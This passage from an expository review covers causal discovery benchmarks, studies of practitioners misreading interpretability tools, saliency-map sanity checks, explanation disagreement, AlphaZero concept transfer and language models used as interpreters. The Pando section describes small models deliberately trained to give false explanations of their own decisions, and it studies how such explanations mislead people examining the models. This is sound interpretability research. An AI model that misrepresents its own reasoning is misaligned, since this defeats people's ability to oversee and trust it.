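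Davis's objection is about how the theorem was found, which doesn't affect whether it holds. But people who study hospital or business records can rarely settle a question by proof. A knot's invariants follow from its definition, so no unrecorded factor can distort the relationship between them, as an unrecorded treatment can in hospital data. Mathematicians can also generate any knot that might disprove a conjecture.

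### Software that draws the diagram

Since adjustment depends on a causal diagram, researchers have tried to infer the diagram from data using software, an approach called causal discovery. This is sometimes possible because different diagrams can produce different patterns of association. In the example of the 100 companies, borrowing and sales are unrelated overall but related among survivors. If borrowing influenced survival and survival influenced sales, borrowing and sales would usually be related overall and unrelated among survivors. Some methods look for these patterns. Others use the shape of the random noise, or train a neural network on many simulated systems whose diagrams are known.

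*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems and a set of real tables with published diagrams. Each method was scored by F1, which combines the share of the arrows a method drew that are correct with the share of the correct arrows it found. A perfect diagram scores 1. The best method on simulated data without interventions was *FoundCause* (2026), a network trained only on simulated systems and designed to allow for hidden confounders. It scored between 0.52 and 0.63 on the three families of simulated systems, but 0.21 on the real tables. A different method had the best score on the real tables, 0.39. On the seven tables that included interventions, the best score was 0.46.

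On simulated systems with 30 variables, more data of the same kind raised the score of *FoundCause* from 0.43 with 100 records to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. The scores on real data may understate how well the methods work, because experts supplied many of the published diagrams used for scoring and nobody has independently verified them.

Jonnalagedda and colleagues used their company data for a similar test. Without seeing the data, experts judged whether each of 71 corporate actions directly affects each of 11 items in a company's accounts. The researchers then measured how well software ranked the direct pairs above the others. The best discovery method had an AUC of 0.70 when ranking the possible effects of the same action, while a simple correlation between each action and later changes in the accounts reached 0.82. The researchers had tuned most of the methods using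 the experts' answers, so these scores are probably too high.

They then gave a statistical test the experts' list of what to adjust for, which should have made direct and indirect effects easier to separate. Instead, the AUC in the main version of the test fell from 0.65 to 0.53, close to guessing. Many actions were too rare for their effects to show, and companies often took several at once. Most of the associations that should have disappeared after adjustment also survived. Even a weak hidden confounder could account for this, since one that explained 1% of the remaining variation in both the action and the outcome would erase the typical surviving association. The experts' diagram may also be wrong, since all three experts agreed on only 95 of the 222 pairs labelled as direct.

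Language models can contribute what they have read about the variables, which the data don't contain. Srivastava and colleagues found that one such method scored an F1 of 0.93 on a well-known medical diagram from a standard collection, but GPT-4 could reproduce much of that collection from memory. On a recent diagram of Alzheimer's disease that the model had not seen, the score was 0.54. Using the language model's diagram as a starting point for a statistical method raised it to 0.67. The models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do, but the gain from combining the two sources is to be expected if each supplies something the other lacks. The Alzheimer's diagram was also a compromise among five experts who disagreed substantially, and it kept any arrow that at least two of them had drawn.

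## How reliably people interpret models

The experts who drew the company diagram often disagreed about which actions affect which accounts. Besides judging causes, people have to read the charts, notice what is odd and decide which explanation to believe. Researchers have tested how well people do this, often by giving them a model with a fault the researchers already know about.

### Reading the charts

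In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with 1994 census data and a model that predicted who earned more than \$50,000. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at age 38.

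Six participants used an additive model and its curves, and five used boosted trees with SHAP charts. All had a printed tutorial and answered questions that pointed toward the problems.

| Problem | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not fit the present | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Ages wrongly set to 38 | 4 |
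| Education recorded twice in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of employer entered under three names | 1 |

Participants noticed an average of only 2.5 problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The two problems that most of them noticed hardly required reading a chart. One participant saw that being 38 had the largest effect on income and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

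Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people who had worked with machine learning. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the false charts had less confidence in the model, so they weren't ignoring the charts completely. But they considered the model about as ready for use as the other group did, and were no more likely to voice suspicions. Across both groups, about two-thirds rated the model highly for deployment.

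For every type of chart, at most 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score axis, and about half misunderstood it completely. Participants with more experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Participants who used the additive model answered more factual questions correctly than those who used SHAP. This gives some support to Rudin's preference for readable models, but the two tools also draw their charts differently, which could explain part of the gap.

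*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports a better result with a different tool. Most of the ten practitioners used it successfully to answer questions, although they struggled with background ideas such as prior probabilities. The paper recommends well-designed tutorials, even for experienced people, but a tutorial isn't enough by itself, since Kaur's participants had one too. In a later paper, Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and members of the public misused interpretability tools or trusted them too much.

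### Catching a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model simple enough to read directly avoids these problems, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. On ordinary apartments, all four versions predicted the same price, so any difference in people's behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

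In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have made them more accurate, because on ordinary apartments the model did better than people who adjusted its predictions.

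The last two apartments each had one bedroom and more than one bathroom. The model added \$350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prices for these apartments were far too high. People who saw the model's weights had the information needed to catch the mistake, but for the apartment with three bathrooms, they stayed closer to the model's price than people who didn't see the weights. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices had the same result. For the apartment with two bathrooms, people without any model made better estimates than people who had one.

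Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared for participants who were told in a note that an apartment was unusual.

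These participants were members of the public doing a short online task for a dollar or two, whereas the Pittsburgh physicians who questioned the asthma rule knew a great deal about pneumonia. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about how well experts would do with a readable model in their own field. The experiments are still good evidence that a readable model doesn't automatically help people catch its mistakes.

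### Explanations that look right

People often judge a saliency map by whether it highlights the object in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that a map can do this while containing almost no information about what the model has learned. Their main test had three steps:

1. Make a saliency map for a trained network.
2. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output.
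3. Make a new map after each replacement and compare it with the original.

By the end, nothing that the network learned is left, so a map that depends on what it learned should have changed a great deal. Maps of the plain gradient changed, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. But maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for predicting "bird", so someone who saw only the map would have no reason to suspect a problem.

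In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorized over 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. Its maps kept the bird's outline after several layers had become random, but the signs changed, so the maps no longer agreed about which pixels counted for or against the prediction. A related method, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, shows why the outline remains:

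$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A black pixel has the value 0, so its attribution $a_i$ is 0 whatever the gradient. If the picture is a white digit on a black background, all the highlighting falls on the digit, even if the model's weights are random.

Later studies partly confirm these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. A correct map had to highlight only that object. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test, so whether a method fails the original test depends partly on the pictures.

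Researchers still use the randomization test on new models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a new image classifier's maps changed greatly after its weights were randomized. This is good evidence that the maps depend on the weights, but a reader could still misunderstand what a highlighted region means.

### Choosing between explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several explanation methods and compared the results, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They rarely compared the numbers themselves, because the methods use different scales. Instead, they compared the top features, their order, and whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction.

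The researchers turned these comparisons into measures. The simplest is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

If two lists of five features share four, their agreement is 0.8. This measure can make methods look more alike than they are when the data has few features. The COMPAS data in the study had seven, so any two lists of five share at least three. Agreement therefore can't fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average 0.71.

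Krishna and colleagues therefore also used stricter measures, which account for order and direction. They compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when the features were whole regions of a picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

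To find out how people deal with such conflicts, the researchers showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. Participants reported at least some disagreement between the explanations in 96% of their answers. They often declined to choose between the two, but those who did choose clearly favored SHAP. In 86% of responses, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favorite method, or didn't know how to decide.

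Some of these disagreements don't mean that either method is wrong, because two methods can answer different questions, as the two versions of SHAP do. A test by Selbæk and Hammer now also provides better evidence for choosing between methods. In it, curves built from SHAP reproduced the models' predictions better than curves built from LIME. Preferring SHAP to LIME on tabular data was therefore reasonable, even if people did so for poor reasons. But the test combined explanations from many cases, so it doesn't establish which method is right about a particular defendant.

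*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare analysts some confusion, but it could also remove disagreement as a useful warning, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### A plausible story for any result

One of Krishna's interviewees described two explanations for the same rejected loan. In the first, a past bankruptcy made rejection more likely, and in the second, it made rejection less likely. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. Plausibility is a poor basis for choosing between the explanations, because the model is the same either way. If the model does treat bankruptcy as a point in an applicant's favor, the second explanation is correct and the first hides a fault in the model.

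People can find a reason for almost anything a tool shows them, and they easily mistake finding a reason for checking the result. One of Kaur's survey participants approved of a model that predicted higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. Another, who saw the false charts, made up an explanation for them and concluded that the result "makes actual sense".

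Experts do this too. The Pittsburgh physicians explained why asthmatics had a low risk of dying, but they could have explained a high risk even more easily, since they already regarded asthma as dangerous. Their explanation is better than the one about widows because it includes claims that someone could check, such as how quickly hospitals treated asthmatics and how many went to intensive care. It still needs those checks, because the ease of coming up with an explanation is not evidence that it is true.

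Researchers have tried several safeguards, with varying amounts of evidence.

People who write down their predictions first can't adjust them later to fit the result. The apartment experiments offer some support for this practice, since people caught more of the readable model's mistakes after making their own estimates. But this compares one experiment with earlier ones that also differed in other ways, such as the amount of practice, so the improvement may have another cause. The researchers also registered their own prediction in advance, that people would follow the simple, readable model more closely, and it failed. Without that record, they could have explained the actual result just as plausibly, for example by saying that people who see how a model works also see its limits.

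**False explanations as controls.** Showing people random weights or rearranged charts measures how much they approve of an explanation that is wrong. In Kaur's survey, people were about as willing to deploy the model after seeing false charts as after seeing real ones, so their willingness is hardly evidence that the real charts made sense. An analyst could also show colleagues false charts before accepting their interpretation of a real one. Kaur and colleagues did not test whether people read charts more carefully when they know some may be false.

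**Independent raters.** Ludwig and Mullainathan kept their own ideas out of the mug-shot study by having one group of outsiders do the naming and another do the rating. The other studies offer little evidence on this safeguard. Two of Kaur's coauthors agreed perfectly when they separately checked a sample of survey answers for signs of suspicion. That shows they had defined suspicion clearly, which is easier than agreeing on what a model has learned. Raters can also share a mistake. When Krishna's participants did choose between two conflicting methods, they often chose the same one, although few had a principled reason.

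**Planted relationships.** Researchers who plant a pattern in the data know what a correct interpretation should include. This is the strongest of the four checks, and without it no one would know that 7 of the 11 data scientists missed the false ages. A single planted problem isn't enough, though, because the number of people who noticed each problem ranged from 1 to 10.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

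A person may also learn to use a pattern without being able to describe it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of what AlphaZero had learned to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

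Much of what such programs learn is already familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts represented inside the network. But *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level and found that its deeper layers match human concepts less closely. Early layers represented ideas such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, while deeper layers did so with 50% to 65%.

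Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that were both useful and new to people. They searched for them as follows:

1. They picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The ideas behind these moves had probably emerged late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero chose with sequences it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the two.
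3. They used examples of each concept to train an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. They kept a concept only if this student improved on new examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept the concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which removed another 27.1%.

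Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived. In the second step, a concept is a list of numbers $v$, one for each unit in a layer of the network. If $z_t^+$ is the layer's activity after $t$ moves of the chosen sequence and $z_t^-$ is its activity after $t$ moves of a rejected one, the researchers solved

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \text{ for every } t$$

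The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the chosen sequence as in the rejected one. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something. Minimizing $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $v$, keeps the number of units involved small.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would have played.

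| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but 8 improvements and 2 declines with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the paper suggests.

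It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. When the researchers trained the early version of AlphaZero, the concept examples worked better than random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they did not run this comparison with the grandmasters. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for the kind of strange, patient move that AlphaZero often plays. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely in players who routinely search for such moves anyway. The new puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random.

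In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoked the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the pawn's advance exposed the opponent's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, but solved two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

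Schut and colleagues describe the concept as the use of tactical threats to reach long-term goals, but admit that it isn't immediately clear what its examples have in common. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood many of the individual plans, but don't establish that they grasped a single idea behind them. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarizes a magazine article that also reports difficulty in judging how complete their understanding was.

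According to the same article, the method is unlikely to work in science, which has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. But the guessing game in the mug-shot study comes fairly close, because its players improved with feedback. Doctors could practice on pairs of heartbeats in the same way. They might learn to recognize the dangerous ones but would still need other evidence to find out what makes them dangerous.

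## Language models as interpreters

In the mug-shot study, people looked at pairs of faces and said what differed. When the examples are texts, a language model can do the same. Dell and Rambachan describe the simplest version, in which researchers give the model two sets of documents, ask what separates them, and check the answer on held-out data. But a language model can read only a limited number of documents at a time, and any two sets differ in many ways unrelated to the outcome. More elaborate methods therefore identify which differences matter before the language model reads anything.

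### Separating mixed ideas with a sparse autoencoder

These methods often start from embeddings, the lists of numbers that place similar texts close together on a map. Language contains far more ideas than an embedding has numbers, so each number reflects several ideas at once. For illustration, take a map of restaurant reviews with two numbers and three ideas:

| Idea | Direction on the map |
|---|---|
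| Food | (1, 0) |
| Service | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Price | (−0.5, −0.87) |

A review that mentions food and service has the coordinates (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the two topics' directions, and one that mentions food and price has (0.5, −0.87). The first coordinate is 0.5 for both, so an analyst who found that it predicts star ratings wouldn't know how to label it.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites each embedding as a longer list in which most entries are zero. Here the longer list would have one entry each for food, service and price, so the two reviews would become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Nobody tells the network which ideas to look for. It turns the embedding $e$ into the longer list $z$, then tries to rebuild the embedding from it:

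$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat e = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU replaces any negative entries with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ to make the rebuilt embedding $\hat e$ as close as possible to $e$. Because each text has at most $k$ nonzero entries, the network rebuilds embeddings best when each entry stands for something that only a few texts have. These entries, usually called features, often match ideas that people have words for.

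The user chooses the length of the list and the value of $k$. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* that a network with 16 features might use one for any mention of price, while a network with 32 might separate high prices from low ones. With too many features, some become redundant or impossible to interpret.

### From features to hypotheses

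Movva and colleagues built a method called HypotheSAEs around this network. It has three steps:

1. Fit a sparse autoencoder to the embeddings of all the texts, without using the outcome. For 200,000 restaurant reviews, the researchers used 1,024 features, with at most 32 active in any review.
2. Predict the outcome from the features with a regression that penalizes large coefficients. Raise the penalty until only 20 features have a coefficient other than zero.
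3. For each of these features, show a language model ten texts in which the feature is strongly active and ten in which it is weakly active, and ask what the first ten have that the others lack. Do this three times and keep the name that best matches the feature on a sample of 200 texts.

The researchers tried the method on restaurant ratings, on speeches by Republicans and Democrats in Congress, and on pairs of headlines for the same article, where the outcome was which headline got more clicks. GPT-4o proposed the names. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether each held-out text had the named property, and a regression tested which of the 20 properties helped predict the outcome.

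| Method | Significant hypotheses (of 60) | Cost for the speeches | Time for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | \$1.29 | 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 24 | \$69.92 | 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 23 | \$0.19 | 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | \$11.02 | 10 hours |

BERTopic groups texts by topic. NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its units. HypoGeniC shows a language model labeled examples and asks it for hypotheses. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers gave NLParam and HypoGeniC at most 20,000 training texts to limit the cost of having a language model read each one. HypoGeniC also used the smaller model to propose hypotheses. But the dataset of headlines was small enough for every method to use all of it, and there HypotheSAEs produced 15 significant hypotheses while the next best method produced 5.

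Some of HypotheSAEs' results are more informative than earlier findings. A previous study of Congress counted phrases and found that "oil companies" was typical of Democrats, but this does not show what Democrats said about the companies. HypotheSAEs produced "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but one of its most predictive hypotheses, that the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", nearly restates a low rating.

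The success rate of 45 in 60 is far higher than that of the 2023 pipeline, in which only 13 of 3,296 candidates remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Part of the difference arises because HypotheSAEs discards unpromising features before naming them, so it tests only 20 hypotheses per dataset. Movva and colleagues divided the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 for 20 hypotheses. For 3,296, the same correction would give about 0.000015, a threshold that a real but modest pattern could easily fail to meet.

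The significant results also depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgments. If it tended to mark any speech that sounded Democratic as critical of oil companies, the hypothesis would pass the test for the wrong reason. An analyst could check for this by having people label a sample of the same speeches.

### Child protection and inflation

Dell and Rambachan report that a language model found five themes in the Michigan case notes, which child-protection investigators write after visiting a family:

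- confirmed harm or injury
- missing, ambiguous or contradictory evidence of abuse
- evidence that the child receives adequate care
- an absent caregiver or an unstable home
- a caregiver who involves the child in dangerous or exploitative conduct

On held-out notes, a predictor that used only these five themes achieved about 84% of the improvement over guessing that a predictor using the notes' embeddings achieved, a measure called completeness.

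This figure depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full predictor has an AUC of 0.80 and the themes reach 0.752. Measured from 0.50, the AUC of guessing, the themes recover 0.252 of the predictor's 0.30 gain, or 84%. If administrative records alone gave an AUC of 0.70, the themes would recover 0.052 of a 0.10 gain, or 52%. The 84% therefore isn't comparable with the 51% for the inflation survey, whose baseline already includes what researchers knew about each respondent.

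About 36% of the investigators outperformed an algorithm trained on the administrative records. The way they used those records didn't explain why, but the themes in their notes might help explain it. The better investigators' notes were 10.1 percentage points more likely to record evidence of adequate care, and 7.3 points more likely to record ambiguous or contradictory evidence of abuse. Perhaps these investigators look harder for evidence against their first impression. But investigators both write the notes and make the decision, so some may select evidence that supports a decision they have already reached. The themes would then predict the decision well even if they had little influence on it.

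The inflation survey was much smaller, with 2,951 answers, of which 589 were held out. Many of the 20 concepts that the language model named matched hand-coded categories, such as monetary policy, government spending and supply chains. Others predicted respondents' expectations but had no close match among the 479 hand-coded features. These included blaming President Biden, particularly by a nickname, and complaints about pipeline shutdowns or government "giveaways".

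### What naming loses

Naming the 20 features in the inflation survey cut their share of the hand-coding's gain from 77% to 51%. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how large such a loss can be. Let $Z$ be 1 when a feature is active in a text, and let $\hat Z$ be 1 when the text has the property in the feature's name. For an outcome $y$ between 0 and 1, define

$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid Z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid Z = 0]\,\big|$$

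and define $S(\hat Z)$ in the same way. Then

$$S(\hat Z) \ge S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(P(\hat Z = 0),\, P(Z = 0))}$$

Precision is how often the feature is active when the named property is present, and recall is how often the property is present when the feature is active. Suppose the feature and the property each occur in 10% of texts, and the average outcome differs by 0.30 between texts with and without the feature. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the difference for the named property is at least $0.30 - 0.1/0.9$, or about 0.19. If they are both 0.75, this minimum falls to about 0.02, so the property could still predict the outcome well but is not guaranteed to.

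An experiment on restaurant reviews shows how much the wording of a feature's name matters. Movva and colleagues generated ten names for each of 20 features, then compared the names that matched the features best with those that matched worst. The best names together explained 76% of the variation in ratings, and the worst explained 61%. For one feature, the best name described disputes over billing or refunds and explained 10% of the variation by itself. The worst described a restaurant's attempts to respond to a problem and explained 0.3%.

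Even a well-chosen name can lose information. A feature's activity is a number, so it can be higher for a furious complaint about a refund than for a passing remark, but the feature's name either applies to a text or doesn't. The language model that checks whether the name applies can also make mistakes. Naming reduced the explained variation in restaurant ratings by about 6 percentage points. It had no measurable effect for the speeches in Congress, where the loss came from keeping only 20 of 4,096 features. For the headlines, most of the loss occurred even earlier, when the autoencoder replaced the embeddings. A better language model could therefore help with the restaurant reviews but would do little for the other two datasets.

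### Testing an account against a known rule

A name that predicts the outcome may still misdescribe how a model works. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* by training 720 small language models to follow rules they had chosen. Each model received ten facts about a case, such as a car's color and horsepower, and answered yes or no. The answer depended on one to four of these facts. Some models also learned to explain their answers correctly, some learned to give false explanations that cited irrelevant facts, and some were not trained to explain their answers.

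GPT-5.1 saw ten cases with a small model's answers and wrote down the rule it thought the model was following. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other cases. The score was the share of cases in which the result matched the small model's own answer, so it didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. In some versions, GPT-5.1 also received one of the following:

| Extra information | No explanation training | Trained to explain truthfully | Trained to explain falsely |
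|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The small model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refinement of gradients | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the small model was the best method when it had learned to give truthful answers and the worst when it had learned to give misleading ones. Someone who doesn't know which kind of model they have would do better with relevance patching, which helped in all three cases. Its scores depended heavily on whether a fact was part of the rule, while the scores from the autoencoder features hardly did.

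This result is compatible with the success of HypotheSAEs because the two studies used autoencoders differently. Movva and colleagues fitted theirs to the texts they were studying and used the outcome to choose among the features. Zhong and colleagues used a ready-made autoencoder for the general language model from which they had made the small models. That autoencoder may have lacked features for rules that the small models learned later.

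Scores fell steeply for more complicated rules. Without extra information, GPT-5.1's rules were right 94.4% of the time when the answer depended on one fact, but only 57.2% when it depended on four. Most of this drop probably comes from having just ten examples. A conventional program that sampled decision trees consistent with the examples and took a majority vote reached only 58.2% on the four-fact rules. A newer language model might not do much better unless it could see more cases or choose which ones to ask about.

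### Explanations with a placebo

An explanation can also be accurate and well written without helping anyone. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of a model that forecasts a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values for 60 weeks into short written explanations. The same two language models then acted as the readers, with no human participants, and made 2,730 judgments in five experiments.

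| Task | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize that a forecast from corrupted data is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

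None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the explanations are useless, because 60 weeks is a small sample and three of the four differences favor them. The readers also had the SHAP values in all these comparisons, so the written explanations gave them little new information. People who can't read a SHAP chart, like many of the practitioners in Kaur's survey, might gain more from them.

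In the placebo experiment, some readers received an explanation written for a different week. They were right 45.8% of the time, about as often as readers with no explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence regardless of its content. The evidence for this is weak, because the increases are about a tenth of a point and the one for the placebo falls just short of statistical significance.

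The result for corrupted data is stronger. The researchers changed the household's past consumption to be far too low in cold weeks and far too high in warm ones, then ran the forecasting model and generated new explanations. Readers called 70% of these forecasts reliable without an explanation and 85% with one. The explanations correctly described how the model had used the false inputs but presented those inputs as if they made sense. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 surely had enough general knowledge to flag a winter with hardly any heating as suspicious, but the researchers had prompted them to explain the forecast. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing readers a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation.

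Both models are old now, and newer ones may be more likely to mention such a problem unprompted. We also can't tell from the study how people would respond to the same explanations.

### Building a model and explaining it

Some systems now use language models to build scientific models as well as describe them. *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) uses a language model to turn a pattern found in a table of data into a mechanism, described in words and with a formula that a computer can run. The instructions, printed in the paper, require the mechanism to include interactions between inputs, so a language model that follows them will describe an interaction whether or not the data contain one. As a check, the paper also tests neutral instructions that allow a simple pattern, or none, and let the language model decline to answer.

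The neutral version of the prompt still includes an instruction to prefer words such as "inhibits" and "enhances" to statistical language. These words are causal, and a table of observations usually can't establish causation. A reader could easily mistake the wording for a finding when it came from the prompt.

*Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) describes a system for scientific simulators, which are programs that imitate a process step by step. The system maps the mechanisms in the simulator's code and restricts the language model's explanations to them. Other language model agents calibrate the simulator, run it, test how sensitive the results are and verify the reasoning. Causal claims are easier to check this way because the system can change one part of the simulator and run it again. However, this checks claims only against the simulator, and a simulator that leaves out an important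 cause will give a wrong explanation of the world.

Language models can also save experts a lot of reading. Anthropic describes the work of Iain Cheeseman, a biologist whose experiments sort genes into hundreds of clusters. Finding what the genes in each cluster have in common means searching the literature gene by gene, which takes hundreds of hours, so most clusters are never examined. Matteo Di Bernardo, a PhD student, studied how Cheeseman did this and set out to automate it. *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (Macke, Gedon and Wahl, 2026) also treats interpreting models as a separate step, after constraining and building them.

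### What people still did

In the text studies, machines found the features, named them and labeled the held-out texts. People chose the outcome, which determines what the names are about. The five themes in the Michigan notes predict whether the agency opens a case. They don't show which children are in danger, and an analysis of later harm might produce different themes. People also decided how specific the names should be. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the default settings of HypotheSAEs could produce a name like "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that was active for European leaders in general. Movva and colleagues changed the settings to get broader names, and note that what counts as too specific depends on the user's needs.

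Researchers can partly calculate whether a finding is new. For the speeches in Congress, Movva and colleagues added the phrases from the earlier study to their regression, and 28 of 33 significant hypotheses still helped to predict the speaker's party. But they had to choose which earlier work to compare against, and a hypothesis can pass this test and still interest no one. The physicist Matthew Schwartz ran into this problem when he used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to apply a set of mathematical tools to other sciences. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) reports that Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first, the connections were often correct but unremarkable, and Schwartz turned to experts in those fields to steer the work toward questions they cared about.

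Machines can already run some experiments on their own. Zhong and colleagues asked an AI agent, Claude Code, to find a better way to recover the small models' rules. It tried 78 variations in about 25 hours for about \$600, while people did little more than keep the process running and encourage the agent. Accuracy on the car-buying models rose from 80.7% with relevance patching to 82.7%, a gain within the margin of error, and the agent found no new kind of evidence. It could work with so little help because the researchers had already defined the score and each trial needed only computing time.

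The Michigan themes suggest another kind of experiment, which Dell and Rambachan propose as a next step. It would train some investigators to look for evidence that contradicts their first impression and test whether their decisions improve. An agency would have to be willing to change how it trains its staff, and someone would have to decide what counts as a better decision about a family.

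## When an explanation is needed and who must give it

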